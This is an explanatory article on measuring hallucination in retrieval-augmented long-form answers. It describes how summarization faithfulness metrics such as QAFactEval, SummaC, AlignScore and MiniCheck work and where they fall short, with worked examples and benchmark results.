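# Measuring hallucination in long-form answers with faithfulness metrics from summarization

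## Long answers, retrieved evidence and two meanings of a correct statement

Long-form question answering (LFQA) is the task of answering a question with one or more paragraphs instead of a short phrase. It suits questions that a name or date cannot answer, such as why almost all boats are white. Most LFQA systems work in two steps. A retriever searches a large collection of text, often Wikipedia, for passages relevant to the question. A language model then writes an answer from the question and those passages, which are its retrieved evidence. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

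The passages give the model a source besides its training, but *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) observes that language models still produce claims that the passages do not support or that conflict with them, even when the relevant evidence is in the prompt. This is usually called hallucination, meaning content that a model presents as fact without support. To measure it in long answers, researchers borrowed metrics from automatic summarization, a field that had already faced the same problem and built tools for checking a summary against its source document.

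*Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2022) includes a system's answer to the search query "dow jones industrial average please?" One retrieved passage dates the first calculation of the industrial average to May 26, 1896. Another describes it as the second-oldest U.S. market index, after the Dow Jones Transportation Average, and names S&P Dow Jones Indices as its owner. The system's answer described an index of the 30 largest U.S. industrial companies, gave the right owner, credited Charles Dow with creating it in 1896, and called it "the oldest and most famous of the Dow averages." Most of this is unobjectionable, but "oldest" is wrong. The model dropped "second" from the retrieved description, and a reader without the passages would have no reason to question the claim.

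### Faithful and factual

"Oldest" is wrong in two ways at once: it conflicts with the passage, and it is untrue. The two can come apart. Faithfulness is the degree to which a text says only what its source or evidence supports. Factuality is the degree to which a text is true of the world, whatever the evidence says. A supported statement is one that follows from the retrieved evidence. If the two Dow passages, as described above, are the whole of the evidence, the combinations look like this:

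| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "The industrial average dates from 1896." A passage gives the date. | "The industrial average dates from 1886," in an answer that copies a misprint from a passage. |
| **Unsupported** | "The index follows 30 companies." Neither passage gives the number. | "The Dow is the oldest of the Dow averages." A passage puts another one first. |

The misprint is invented, but the problem it illustrates is real, and Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) created it deliberately in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They had a language model rewrite half of the retrieved passages with plausible errors in dates, people and places, to encourage answers that were faithful to the passages but factually wrong.

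Terminology in this area is inconsistent. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish faithfulness from factuality as above, but they point out that some earlier work took the input document as the standard of "fact," which makes the two terms equivalent. Summarization papers also write "factual consistency" when they mean agreement with the source, which is faithfulness. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) states the distinction more formally. It divides an answer into claims and compares each with a reference text. Under the faithfulness criterion, the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim does not follow from the reference. Under the factual-correctness criterion, it counts as one if at least one claim contradicts the reference, or is checkable and untrue. The reference in that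 paper is a set of model answers, but passages can be used instead. "The index follows 30 companies" fails the faithfulness criterion but passes the factual-correctness criterion. Because a single failing claim makes the whole answer a hallucination, longer answers are at greater risk simply because they contain more claims.

Errors against the source come in two kinds. An intrinsic error conflicts with the source. An extrinsic error is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, drew this line in a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article covered Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as the likely rival. A summary that called Khan a "former London mayor" had combined material from the article wrongly, an intrinsic error.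 Another summary added the year of the election, 2016, which the article never gave. That is extrinsic, and also correct. (Maynez and colleagues counted any misuse of the document's material as intrinsic; later surveys narrowed the term to outright contradiction.)

Whether an error is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on what counts as the source. A weaker version of Su and colleagues' system described the Dow as an index of 30 major stock indexes. Ji and colleagues class this error as intrinsic because Wikipedia describes the Dow as an index of 30 companies. The same error would be extrinsic if the source were only the two passages described above, which give no number. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, a survey by Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), reports that the metrics then in use did not distinguish between the two kinds of error. Either a contradiction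 or a harmless addition could lower a score.

In 2020, anyone who treated unsupported content in a machine's summary as false would usually have been right. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in more than 70% of the machine summaries they examined, and over 90% of the extrinsic additions were wrong. The same assumption would have failed for summaries written by journalists, since 77% of the BBC's own summaries contained something the article did not support, and the researchers presumed those to be accurate. It is also less reliable for newer models. Fadeeva and colleagues split the long answers of a small Llama model into 1,782 claims and labelled each one for truth and for support. About 91% were true and only 37% were faithful to the passages, so more than half of all the claims must have been true but unsupported, and even a flawless faithfulness metric would have marked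 them as hallucinated. The proportion is not typical, because the prompt told the model to draw equally on the passages and on its own knowledge. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that hallucination in such systems ought to mean factual error, while other researchers apply the word to anything the passages do not support.

### The trouble with word overlap

Before researchers applied faithfulness metrics from summarization to question answering, they scored long answers by comparing them with human-written ones. The standard tool was ROUGE, a family of scores that measure shared wording. One of them, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) recounts that early work applied ROUGE to ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from the Reddit forum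 "Explain Like I'm Five."

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that topped the public ELI5 leaderboard, then showed that ROUGE-L scores on ELI5 are a poor measure of answer quality. Simply repeating the question five times scored 20.0 on the validation questions. RAG, a well-known retrieval system, scored 16.1, slightly less than a randomly chosen answer to another question. Their own system scored 24.4, while the longest human answer to each question scored 21.2 when compared with the other human answers. Yet people who saw the two side by side preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. ROUGE-L probably fails here because an open question, such as what causes traffic, has many good answers with few words in common.

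In another experiment that bears directly on faithfulness, they replaced the retrieved passages with random paragraphs from Wikipedia and ran the system again. ROUGE-L fell from 24.4 to 24.2, and human judges had trouble choosing between the two sets of answers. The system was barely using its evidence, and this could not be seen from its leaderboard score.

Another weakness of overlap scores, which better reference answers would not fix, is that they weigh all words about equally. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, give the example of two sentences about writing a paper in Vancouver that have opposite meanings but differ only by the word "not."

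Often there is no reference answer anyway. ELI5 is unusual in having about 12 human answers per question. Most large summarization datasets have one reference per document, and *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) found that cutting the references from 11 to one roughly halved the correlation between overlap scores and human judgments. A deployed system answering a new question has no reference at all. People can judge answers without a reference, but only slowly. Krishna and colleagues' volunteers needed about two minutes for each pair of answers and were often unfamiliar with the subject. A reference-free metric needs no reference answer because it scores a text against its input alone.

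### How the borrowing began

Summarization researchers were already building such metrics, because they had a document to check against and summaries that misreported it. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, quote a news story about the death of the world's oldest person, born on March 5, 1898. A summarization model wrote that the person "has died on March 5, 1898." The summary copies the date from the article but attaches it to the death instead of the birth, an error that metrics based on counting shared words are bad at detecting.

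Their remedy, like that of Wang and colleagues in the same year, was to turn the summary into questions. In Wang and colleagues' metric, QAGS, one model generates questions about the summary, and a second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the document. The score is the average similarity of the paired answers, measured by the words they share. In their example, a summary of a rugby report includes the false claim that Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season. When the second model is asked who scored their first try of the season, it answers Sinfield from the summary and Joel Moon from the report, which exposes the error and shows where it is. Durmus and colleagues' metric, FEQA, starts from important phrases in the summary, generates a question for each, and checks whether the document yields the same phrase as the answer. Neither metric needs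 a reference summary.

Early results for these QA-based metrics were encouraging but uneven. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAGS reached a correlation of about 0.55 with human judgments, against 0.30 for the best overlap score. On BBC summaries, which reword their articles much more heavily, it reached only 0.17, against 0.13. Durmus and colleagues reported that, of the metrics they tried, only FEQA correlated with human judgments on the BBC data at all. Maynez and colleagues tested their own question-based check on the same kind of summaries and found a correlation of 0.04, worse than ROUGE. They suspected that errors accumulated from one model to the next, beginning with questions generated from summaries that were already wrong. The three groups used different models and samples, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the method depends heavily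 on its components.

QAGS and FEQA generate questions from the summary, which tests precision, or whether the document supports what the summary says. QuestEval, by Scialom and colleagues, also generates questions from the document and checks whether the summary contains the answers, which tests recall, or coverage. A trained model gives more weight to questions about important content, and the final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision alone correlated at 0.47 with human ratings of consistency with the document and at 0.22 with ratings of relevance, while recall alone correlated at 0.31 and 0.38. The combined score did best on average, but precision alone was a better measure of faithfulness. Researchers later applied QAFactEval, a newer question-based metric, to long answers.

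Krishna and colleagues had already listed faithfulness metrics from summarization, including FEQA and QAGS, as one possible replacement for ROUGE. Ji and colleagues made the suggestion more definite a year later, but did not test it experimentally. In their survey, they found no automatic metric designed for hallucination in generated answers, and wrote that the question-based metrics from summarization could "be easily adopted" for long-form answers.

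Su and colleagues had meanwhile tried something cruder, with QAGS and FEQA as their stated inspiration. They took questions with known short answers from two datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, had their system write a long answer to each, and counted how often the known answer appeared somewhere in the text:

short-answer recall = long answers that contain the known short answer ÷ all questions

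On Natural Questions, T5, a model without retrieval, scored about 5%, while Su and colleagues' system and its strongest rival both scored 43.93%. On another set of questions, however, human judges preferred Su and colleagues' answers for factual correctness 62% of the time and the rival's 4%. The count evidently separates systems that find the right material from those that do not, but it may miss finer differences. It is also an odd measure of faithfulness, since the formula does not use the retrieved passages and gives full credit for a correct name inside a false sentence. Ji and colleagues noted that nobody had checked the measure against human ratings of faithfulness.

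Their proposal treats the retrieved passages as the document and the answer as the summary, and leaves the metrics unchanged. Long answers differ from summaries in some ways, however. A long answer has to address a question, which is left out when the answer is compared only with the passages. It usually draws on several documents, which may repeat, complement or contradict one another, as Ji and colleagues note. It may also contain content that comes from the model's training rather than the passages. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus on whether true additions of this kind are a fault even in summaries, and in an answer they may be the most useful part.

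## How QAFactEval turns a text into questions and a score

By 2021 researchers had several question-based metrics, but they disagreed on whether these worked better than entailment models, which judge whether one text follows from another. In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) point to uneven comparisons, since studies used different underlying models, fed them documents in pieces of different sizes, and often tested on a single dataset. The team therefore split the question-based design into its parts, tried several options for each, and named the best combination QAFactEval.

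Below, "text" means the summary or long answer that the metric checks, and "source" means the document or retrieved passages it checks the text against.

### The steps

1. A parser picks out the noun phrases in the text, such as "the band" or "two shows." Each becomes an expected answer.
2. A question generator reads the text and writes one question for each phrase, aiming for a question that the phrase answers. The generator is BART-large, a language model trained on QA2D, a dataset of plain statements and the question-answer pairs that match them.
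3. A question-answering model, Electra-large, tries to answer each question from the text itself. This should be easy, since the question came from there. The metric drops the question if the model finds no answer, or if its answer and the expected phrase share too few words (an F1 score, which balances precision and recall, below 0.60).
4. Electra-large tries the remaining questions again, this time reading only the source. It either copies out a span of words or reports that the source has no answer.
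5. If the source has no answer, the phrase scores 0. Otherwise a trained model called LERC rates how well the source's answer matches the expected phrase.
6. The metric averages the scores.

As a formula, for a text with *n* questions left after step 3:

score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) ÷ n

where mᵢ = 0 if the source has no answer to question *i*, and otherwise mᵢ = LERC's rating of the match between the expected phrase and the source's answer.

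Every surviving phrase has equal weight in this average, whether it is the main point of the text or a passing detail. Since all the questions come from the text, the score measures precision, not coverage. The metric also never directly tests verbs or other words outside noun phrases. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) examined summaries in which people had marked each unsupported word and found that about 26% of those words were outside noun phrases and names. A wrong verb can lower the score only if it appears in a question about a noun phrase.

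### LERC and its scale

Earlier metrics mostly compared answers by counting shared words, which fails when the source and the text use different words for the same thing. *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch and Roth, 2022) gives the example of "emergency responders" and "paramedics". The word overlap between them is zero, but LERC gave the pair 0.62 out of 1.

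LERC comes from *MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020), which collected human ratings for about 40,000 answers to reading-comprehension questions, on a scale where 1 means completely wrong, 3 half right and 5 perfect. LERC is a language model trained to predict the rating from the passage, the question, the correct answer and the candidate answer. Including the passage helps the model rate answers. For example, the correct answer to a question about the doors in a story was "soundproofed," and one candidate repeated the story's whole sentence about the soundproofing. The raters gave it 5 and LERC gave it 4.98, while ROUGE-L, an overlap score, gave it 0.15 out of 1.

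Chen and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of candidate answers that differed in one respect, such as a "not" or a swap of who did what to whom, and LERC preferred the better answer in only 80% of them. They also left out of one dataset every case where both answers were numbers, on the grounds that an answer is always wrong if the numbers differ. This saved the raters time, but it may have given LERC little training in telling numbers apart.

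The QAFactEval paper is unclear about its scoring scale. Fabbri and colleagues describe LERC's output as running from 1 to 5, but the match scores in their examples are 0.20, 0.30, 0.80 and 1.00, and they don't explain how to convert one scale to the other. Later users seem to have worked with the raw scale. *RQUGE* (Mohammadshahi, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) reuses the same trained matching model to grade generated questions and describes its output as 1 to 5. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) reports QAFactEval scores with a maximum of 5. Kamoi and colleagues used 6.0 as the "no error found" value for phrases whose questions the filter had dropped, which would make little sense if scores stopped at 1. The released code therefore probably returns an average between 0 and about 5.

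Dividing by 5 would put that average between 0 and 1 without changing the order of any two texts. On the raw scale, a completely wrong match gets about 1 and a question with no answer gets 0, so a contradiction lowers the score slightly less than an unsupported addition does. Another natural conversion, subtracting 1 from each LERC rating and then dividing by 4, would remove that gap. The paper's first example has the Knicks beating the Bucks in the summary and the Rockets in the source. Its match score of 0.20 could be a rating of 1 divided by 5 or a rating of 1.8 converted the other way, so the example doesn't show which conversion the paper uses. It helps to check the scale before comparing QAFactEval scores from two papers.

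### An example worked by hand

Suppose the question is why bread dough rises, and the system has retrieved this invented passage:

> Yeast eats the sugar in dough. The only gas it gives off is carbon dioxide, which makes the dough rise.

The system answers:

> Yeast eats sugar and gives off oxygen. The process takes two hours.

"Sugar" is supported. "Oxygen" is an intrinsic error, because it conflicts with the passage. "Two hours" is extrinsic, since the passage gives no time. The answer has two more noun phrases, "yeast" and "the process," and the metric asks about those as well. With plausible questions and LERC ratings in round numbers, the calculation might go like this:

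| Expected phrase | Question | Answer found in the text | Answer found in the passage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | What eats sugar and gives off oxygen? | Yeast | none | 0 |
| sugar | What does yeast eat? | sugar | sugar | 5 |
| oxygen | What does yeast give off? | oxygen | carbon dioxide | 1 |
| The process | How long does it take? | two hours | not asked | dropped |
| two hours | How long does the process take? | two hours | none | 0 |

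The score is (0 + 5 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1.5 out of 5. Dividing by 5 gives 0.30, and the other conversion gives 0.25.

The intrinsic error passes the answerability check in step 4 because the passage names a gas. LERC then detects the error by comparing "oxygen" with "carbon dioxide." The extrinsic error never reaches LERC because the passage has no answer to the question. The filter in step 3 removes a bad question rather than detecting an error in the answer. The generator was supposed to write a question whose answer was "the process," but it wrote one about time.

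"Yeast" scores 0 even though the passage supports everything the answer says about yeast except that it gives off oxygen. Its question copies "gives off oxygen" from the answer, and nothing in the passage fits that description. Kamoi and colleagues call this an inherited error. If Electra-large returned "yeast" anyway, the phrase would score 5 and the score for the whole answer would rise from 1.5 to 2.75.

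In one set of unfaithful one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, Kamoi and colleagues found that 93% of QAFactEval's questions had inherited an extrinsic error, compared with 45% of the questions from QuestEval, an earlier metric that also generates questions from the source. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval correctly marked 93% of supported phrases as supported when their questions had no inherited errors, and 65% when the questions contained an extrinsic one. A crude rule that flags any content word missing from the source located errors better than either metric in all three of their test sets. Using questions written by people did not fix the problem. A low QAFactEval score may therefore be correct for a whole text even when the scores for individual phrases flag the wrong words.

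### The benchmark behind the design

Fabbri and colleagues chose the components by testing them on SummaC, a benchmark that Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) assembled from six existing datasets in which people had checked machine-written summaries against the original news articles. The datasets used different rating schemes, so Laban and colleagues converted every rating to either "consistent" or "inconsistent". The standard for "consistent" is strict. In SummEval, one of the six datasets, every rater had to give the summary full marks. A summary also counts as inconsistent if it adds accurate information that the article does not contain.

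A metric that outputs a number needs a threshold to turn it into one of the two labels. The benchmark sets a separate threshold for each dataset, using a validation portion, and then measures balanced accuracy on the rest:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (consistent summaries labelled correctly ÷ all consistent summaries + inconsistent summaries labelled correctly ÷ all inconsistent summaries)

Plain accuracy would be misleading here because the share of consistent summaries ranges from about 6% in one dataset to 91% in another, so a metric could do well by always giving the more common label. The same strategy would score exactly 50% in balanced accuracy. Because the thresholds are separate, a good result on SummaC also does not provide a cutoff for use elsewhere. Someone who wants to sort long answers into faithful and unfaithful would need labelled answers to choose a cutoff.

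Fabbri and colleagues changed some of the benchmark's data. The largest change was to the Polytope dataset, where the original benchmark had counted omissions and certain additions as inconsistencies. They found that the summaries labelled inconsistent for these reasons mostly copied text from their articles and said nothing unfaithful to them, so they relabelled those summaries as consistent. This raised Polytope's share of consistent summaries from under 7% to 87%. The results in their paper are therefore not directly comparable with those in the original benchmark's paper.

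### Why these components

The QAFactEval paper tests how much each component matters by changing one at a time. It sets the thresholds on 80% of the validation data and tests on the remaining 20%.

| Version of the metric | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full QAFactEval | 77.5 |
| Names only, instead of all noun phrases | 66.4 |
| Question generator: T5-base trained on SQuAD | 67.0 |
| Question generator: BART-large trained on SQuAD | 74.3 |
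| Answering model: the weakest of those tried | 75.7 |
| Matching: exact match | 68.4 |
| Matching: word-overlap F1 | 71.7 |
| Matching: original LERC | 71.8 |
| Matching: none, only whether the source has an answer | 73.3 |
| No question filter | 73.8 |
| No zero for unanswerable questions | 72.1 |
| Neither filter nor zero | 67.4 |

Restricting the expected answers to names hurt the metric most, probably because it left too few phrases to ask about. The summaries contained about three names on average, while every other way of selecting phrases yielded more than ten. A metric limited to names would have generated no questions for the bread example.

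The choice of question generator mattered almost as much. The best one, BART trained on QA2D, writes less fluent questions than some others. Its questions are also longer, at about 17 words or word pieces against about 10, and take most of their wording from the text. Only about 20% of their words are new, against 47% for the T5 generator, which sometimes makes things up. One summary in the paper says that the pundit Paul Merson is unhappy with Andros Townsend's selection for England. BART's question was "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?" Although this is barely grammatical, the answering model returned "Townsend's call-up," a perfect match. A more fluent generator produced a question about what Merson was not happy with, and the model returned "he shouldn't have been in the squad." That answer is reasonable but scored 0.30.

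A short question can also have more than one right answer. Kamoi and colleagues describe a summary that mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. If the question is where there was heavy rain, a model reading the full article could just as well answer "Norfolk and Lincolnshire," and the metric would then mark "Cambridgeshire" as wrong even though the article supports it.

Long questions avoid this but inherit more errors. These errors do little harm on SummaC, which tests only whether a summary is fully consistent. A question can inherit an error only from a text that already contains one, so the extra zeros fall on summaries that should score low anyway. They would matter more to someone who reads the score as the share of a long answer that is supported, because an answer with one bad sentence could lose credit for every noun phrase in that sentence, including the supported ones.

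Exact match does badly because it treats any difference in wording as a mismatch. But the original LERC was only 0.1 points better than simple word overlap. Most of the gain came when Fabbri and colleagues retrained LERC from a larger language model, RoBERTa-large, which brought the metric to 77.3. Extra pre-training on question answering added the last 0.2. Deutsch and Roth found something similar when they put the original LERC into FEQA, the question-based metric by Durmus and colleagues. FEQA's correlation with human judgments of faithfulness was 0.18 using LERC and 0.20 using word overlap, a negligible difference. They suspect that a sophisticated matcher adds little because summarization systems copy so much of their wording. A system that rewords its passages would produce more paraphrases for the matcher to recognize.

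Checking only whether the source contains an answer to each question, regardless of what the answer is, scored 73.3, higher than both exact match and word overlap. Detecting questions that the source cannot answer must therefore account for much of the metric's power.

This also explains why the answering model hardly matters. Replacing Electra-large with other models, some of them much smaller, lowered performance by between 0.1 and 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues had found the same thing with QAGS. Their best answering model on a standard question-answering test gave a slightly lower correlation with human ratings of CNN and Daily Mail summaries than their weakest. But in the QAFactEval experiment, Electra-large still decided which questions were answerable, whichever model supplied the answers. The result therefore shows that the wording of the answers is not the main limit on the metric,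 but not that a weak model could do the whole job.

### What the filter and the zero are for

The filter keeps garbled questions that no source could answer from counting against the text. Without a zero for unanswerable questions, the metric would have to accept the answering model's best guess every time, which can hide an error. Suppose a summary attributes an action to a person named in the article who did not do it. The article doesn't answer the question of who did it, but a model forced to choose may well pick that name because it appears there. LERC then compares the name with itself and gives full marks. Removing either safeguard lowers performance by 4 to 5 points, and removing both lowers it by about 10.

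Scoring unanswerable questions as zero also causes errors. In one of the paper's examples, a news story reports that the rock group Twisted Sister will tour for the last time and that "the band" will play two shows in honor of someone named Pero. The summary reads "The band will perform two shows," which is almost a copy of the source. The question generated for "the band" was "Who will perform two shows?", and Electra-large wrongly classified it as unanswerable from the story. When forced to answer, it produced "Twisted Sister," which LERC scored at 0.80. QAFactEval replaced that score with zero, so a supported phrase was scored the same as a fabricated one.

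Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the question may have been too general or the article too noisy. Either problem could easily occur in long-form question answering, where the source is several passages from different documents and the answer often uses general phrases like "the process" or "the company." This is a guess from one example, but it concerns the part of the metric that contributes most to its accuracy.

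### Results on summaries

On the SummaC test data, QAFactEval reached an average balanced accuracy of 77.8%. The best entailment metric in the comparison, a model trained on the MNLI dataset, reached 75.7%, and QuestEval reached 68.2%. The paper's abstract reports a 14% improvement over earlier question-based metrics. That figure is relative to QuestEval's score, and the absolute difference is 9.6 percentage points.

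| Dataset | Articles from | QAFactEval | MNLI entailment | QuestEval | QAFactEval-NLI, tuned on labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGS | CNN/Daily Mail | 75.1 | 67.6 | 59.4 | 78.1 |
| XSF | BBC | 63.1 | 61.5 | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Polytope | CNN/Daily Mail | 79.8 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 83.7 |
| FactCC | CNN/Daily Mail | 84.1 | 89.8 | 66.5 | 89.3 |
| SummEval | CNN/Daily Mail | 80.9 | 78.7 | 68.4 | 80.5 |
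| FRANK | both | 83.9 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 84.3 |
| Average | | 77.8 | 75.7 | 68.2 | 79.5 |

QAFactEval's lead over QuestEval is large and holds on all six datasets, but its lead over entailment is small, reverses on FactCC, and is not marked in the paper as statistically significant. A balanced accuracy of 77.8% means the metric still mislabels about 22% of summaries, averaged over the two classes. QAFactEval is probably also slow. Laban and colleagues did not test it, but they timed QuestEval, which has a similar chain of models, at about 23 documents per minute, compared with more than 430 for their own entailment metrics.

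QAFactEval's weakest result is on XSF, the heavily reworded, or "abstractive," BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated. It scores 63.1% there, not far above chance. Its correlation with human judgments also drops, from 0.61 on SummEval to 0.29 on XSF, where QuestEval's correlation is 0.45.

Part of this gap may be due to the labels. The XSF annotators marked individual words, and the best metric on that dataset, at 68.8%, compares texts word by word. But the gap also appears in two other collections that include both kinds of summary, FRANK and the summaries that Wang and colleagues had people rate for QAGS. QAFactEval's correlation in FRANK was 0.66 for CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.32 for BBC ones. In the QAGS data it was 0.68 and 0.44. Other metrics mostly did worse on the BBC summaries too, so the problem is not unique to QAFactEval.

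SummaC contains only news summaries, so any conclusion about long answers is an inference. A long answer that combines several passages, explains them in simpler words and fills gaps from the model's training looks more like a BBC summary than a set of near-copied highlights. If the pattern carries over, QAFactEval should be most reliable on answers that stay close to the wording of their passages and least reliable on those that add material. When an answer adds something, the question about it can't be answered from the passages, so the phrase gets 0 whether the addition is true or false. On the raw LERC scale, a correct fact from outside the passages would score slightly lower than a direct contradiction of them.

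### Adding entailment

Question-based and entailment metrics seem to catch partly different errors, since QAFactEval works phrase by phrase and an entailment metric scores whole sentences. Fabbri and colleagues therefore combined QAFactEval with SCConv, the entailment metric from the SummaC paper, in a metric called QAFactEval-NLI. This metric sorts the phrase scores into a histogram instead of averaging them, so that a text with a few zeros among many high scores looks different from one with middling scores throughout. A small trained layer reduces the histogram to a single number, and another layer takes a weighted combination of that number and SCConv's score.

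Those layers need training data. Training them on 50,000 artificial examples, made by corrupting correct summaries, brought the combination to 78.3%, barely above QAFactEval alone. Tuning it on human labels from each dataset's validation set raised this to 79.5%, the only overall result that the paper marks as a significant improvement on earlier work. Tuning either metric separately on the same labels did not help, which supports the idea that the two metrics carry different information.

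The right balance between them seems to vary with the kind of text. Tuning on the pooled labels from all six datasets was no better than tuning on each one separately, and on the BBC summaries in XSF the tuned combination did worse than QAFactEval alone, at 60.9%. Getting the same benefit on long answers would probably require labeling long answers and tuning the combination again.

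## Entailment models, claim checkers and language-model judges

QAFactEval checks for errors by generating questions and comparing answers. Other metrics use a model to judge directly whether the source supports the text. They differ mainly in how much text the model processes at once and how it was trained.

### Comparing sentences in pairs

An entailment model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It outputs three probabilities: that the hypothesis follows from the premise, that it contradicts the premise, and that it does neither. Most of these models learned from pairs of single sentences, and Laban and colleagues found that they failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. Their metric, which shares the name SummaC with their benchmark, therefore works on sentence pairs:

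1. It splits the source and the text into sentences.
2. The entailment model reads every source sentence with every text sentence. The entailment probabilities form a matrix, with a row for each source sentence and a column for each text sentence.
3. For each text sentence, the metric keeps the highest probability in the column, which is the support from the best single source sentence.
4. It averages these maximums.

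In the paper's example, the summary has three sentences, with maximums of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average to a score of 0.67. The third sentence is unsupported, and deleting it would raise the score to 0.985. When the model processed the whole document and the whole summary at once, it gave an entailment probability of 0.91 despite the unsupported sentence.

Keeping only the best source sentence causes a different problem. Suppose a passage reads "Yeast gives off carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide makes dough rise." An answer repeats the first sentence and then adds, correctly, that the gas from yeast makes dough rise. With invented but plausible probabilities, the matrix looks like this:

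| | "Yeast gives off carbon dioxide." | "The gas from yeast makes dough rise." |
|---|---|---|
| **"Yeast gives off carbon dioxide."** | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| **"Carbon dioxide makes dough rise."** | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| **Maximum** | 0.98 | 0.20 |

The score is (0.98 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.59, although the passage supports everything in the answer. Neither source sentence alone establishes the second claim, and the model never receives them together. Laban and colleagues call this sentence fusion. When they paired each summary sentence with two neighbouring source sentences, the accuracy of their best version rose only from 74.4% to 74.7%. This pairing would not help when the two facts are in different passages.

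The metric also ignores contradiction. In the example by Fabbri and colleagues, a summary says the Knicks beat the wrong team, and the entailment model gives a 0.90 probability that the summary contradicts the relevant source sentence. The metric discards this and keeps 0.08, the highest support from any source sentence. Intrinsic and extrinsic errors therefore both score near zero. Laban and colleagues tried adding the contradiction probabilities, but accuracy changed by no more than a point.

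Better training data reduced the need to split the texts. With a model trained only on MNLI, a standard entailment dataset, the maximum-and-average method scored 70.3% on the SummaC benchmark, compared with 56.4% when the model was given both texts whole. Laban and colleagues then added VitaminC, a dataset built from factual revisions to Wikipedia, in which a small change in wording can reverse the label. With VitaminC added to the training data, both methods scored 72.1%.

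*TRUE* (2022), which compares 12 metrics on 11 datasets, includes an entailment model based on T5 with 11 billion parameters. The model takes the whole source as the premise and the whole text as the hypothesis, without using a matrix, and its score is the probability of entailment. Because it processes the whole source at once, it may be able to combine information from several source sentences.

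The study evaluates metrics by AUC, the chance that a metric scores a randomly chosen consistent text higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Guessing gives 50%. The T5 model reached 81.5%, SummaC 81.4%, and Q², a question-based metric, 80.7%. Averaging the three scores for each text raised the AUC to 86.0%, which is further evidence that question-based and entailment metrics catch partly different errors.

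All three metrics did worse once the source exceeded about 200 words. They also missed small errors in mostly correct text. For example, all three misjudged a text that called "philately" a French word, when its source described it as the English version of a French word. *TRUE* suggests that taking the lowest score in a text instead of the average might catch such errors, but with more false alarms. Some of the apparent failures were labeling errors, since 35 of 80 examples that all three got wrong had an incorrect human label.

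### Checkers trained for the job

Entailment datasets are a poor match for checking long documents, so researchers began to assemble training data for this purpose. In 2023, Zha and colleagues released AlignScore, which relies on a large quantity of training data. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how Zha's team converted more than 30 datasets from seven language tasks, including paraphrasing, fact verification and question answering, into examples with a source, a claim and a label. This gave them 4.7 million examples for training RoBERTa, a fairly small language model.

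In a question-answering dataset, for instance, the passage becomes the source, and the question and its answer become the claim. Such datasets rarely include wrong answers, so another model generated some. Many of these were in fact right, or nearly so, which trained the checker to reject supported claims. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi removed bad examples like these and kept about a tenth of the data. A RoBERTa model trained on the remainder did slightly better than AlignScore, with an average AUC of 84.1% against 83.2%.

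AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the text being scored into sentences. It scores each sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence, and averages these scores. SummaC does the same with single source sentences instead of chunks. With AlignScore, a claim can therefore draw on several source sentences if they fall in the same chunk. AlignScore misses some small changes to names. When Wang, Kulkarni and Qi changed "Marie Louise," the name of Napoleon's wife, to "Mari Louze," the score fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

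*MiniCheck* (2024) presents a checker trained on far fewer examples, many of them designed to require combining sentences. GPT-3.5 breaks a human-written claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only when read together, like the two sentences about yeast above. GPT-4 then writes a document that contains all these sentences and therefore supports the claim. For a negative example, it writes the document again without one of the sentences. The two documents are nearly identical but have opposite labels, so the checker can't succeed by matching topics or vocabulary.

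For another set of examples, the researchers had GPT-4 summarize part of a real document in one sentence, then deleted source sentences one at a time to see which facts lost their support. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment dataset and used them all to train a 770-million-parameter Flan-T5 model.

MiniCheck takes one sentence of the answer and one document and returns the probability that the document supports the sentence. If there are several documents, it keeps the highest probability, which assumes that one document is enough to support each sentence. A sentence that combines two retrieved passages therefore causes the same problem as in the yeast example unless the user joins the passages first.

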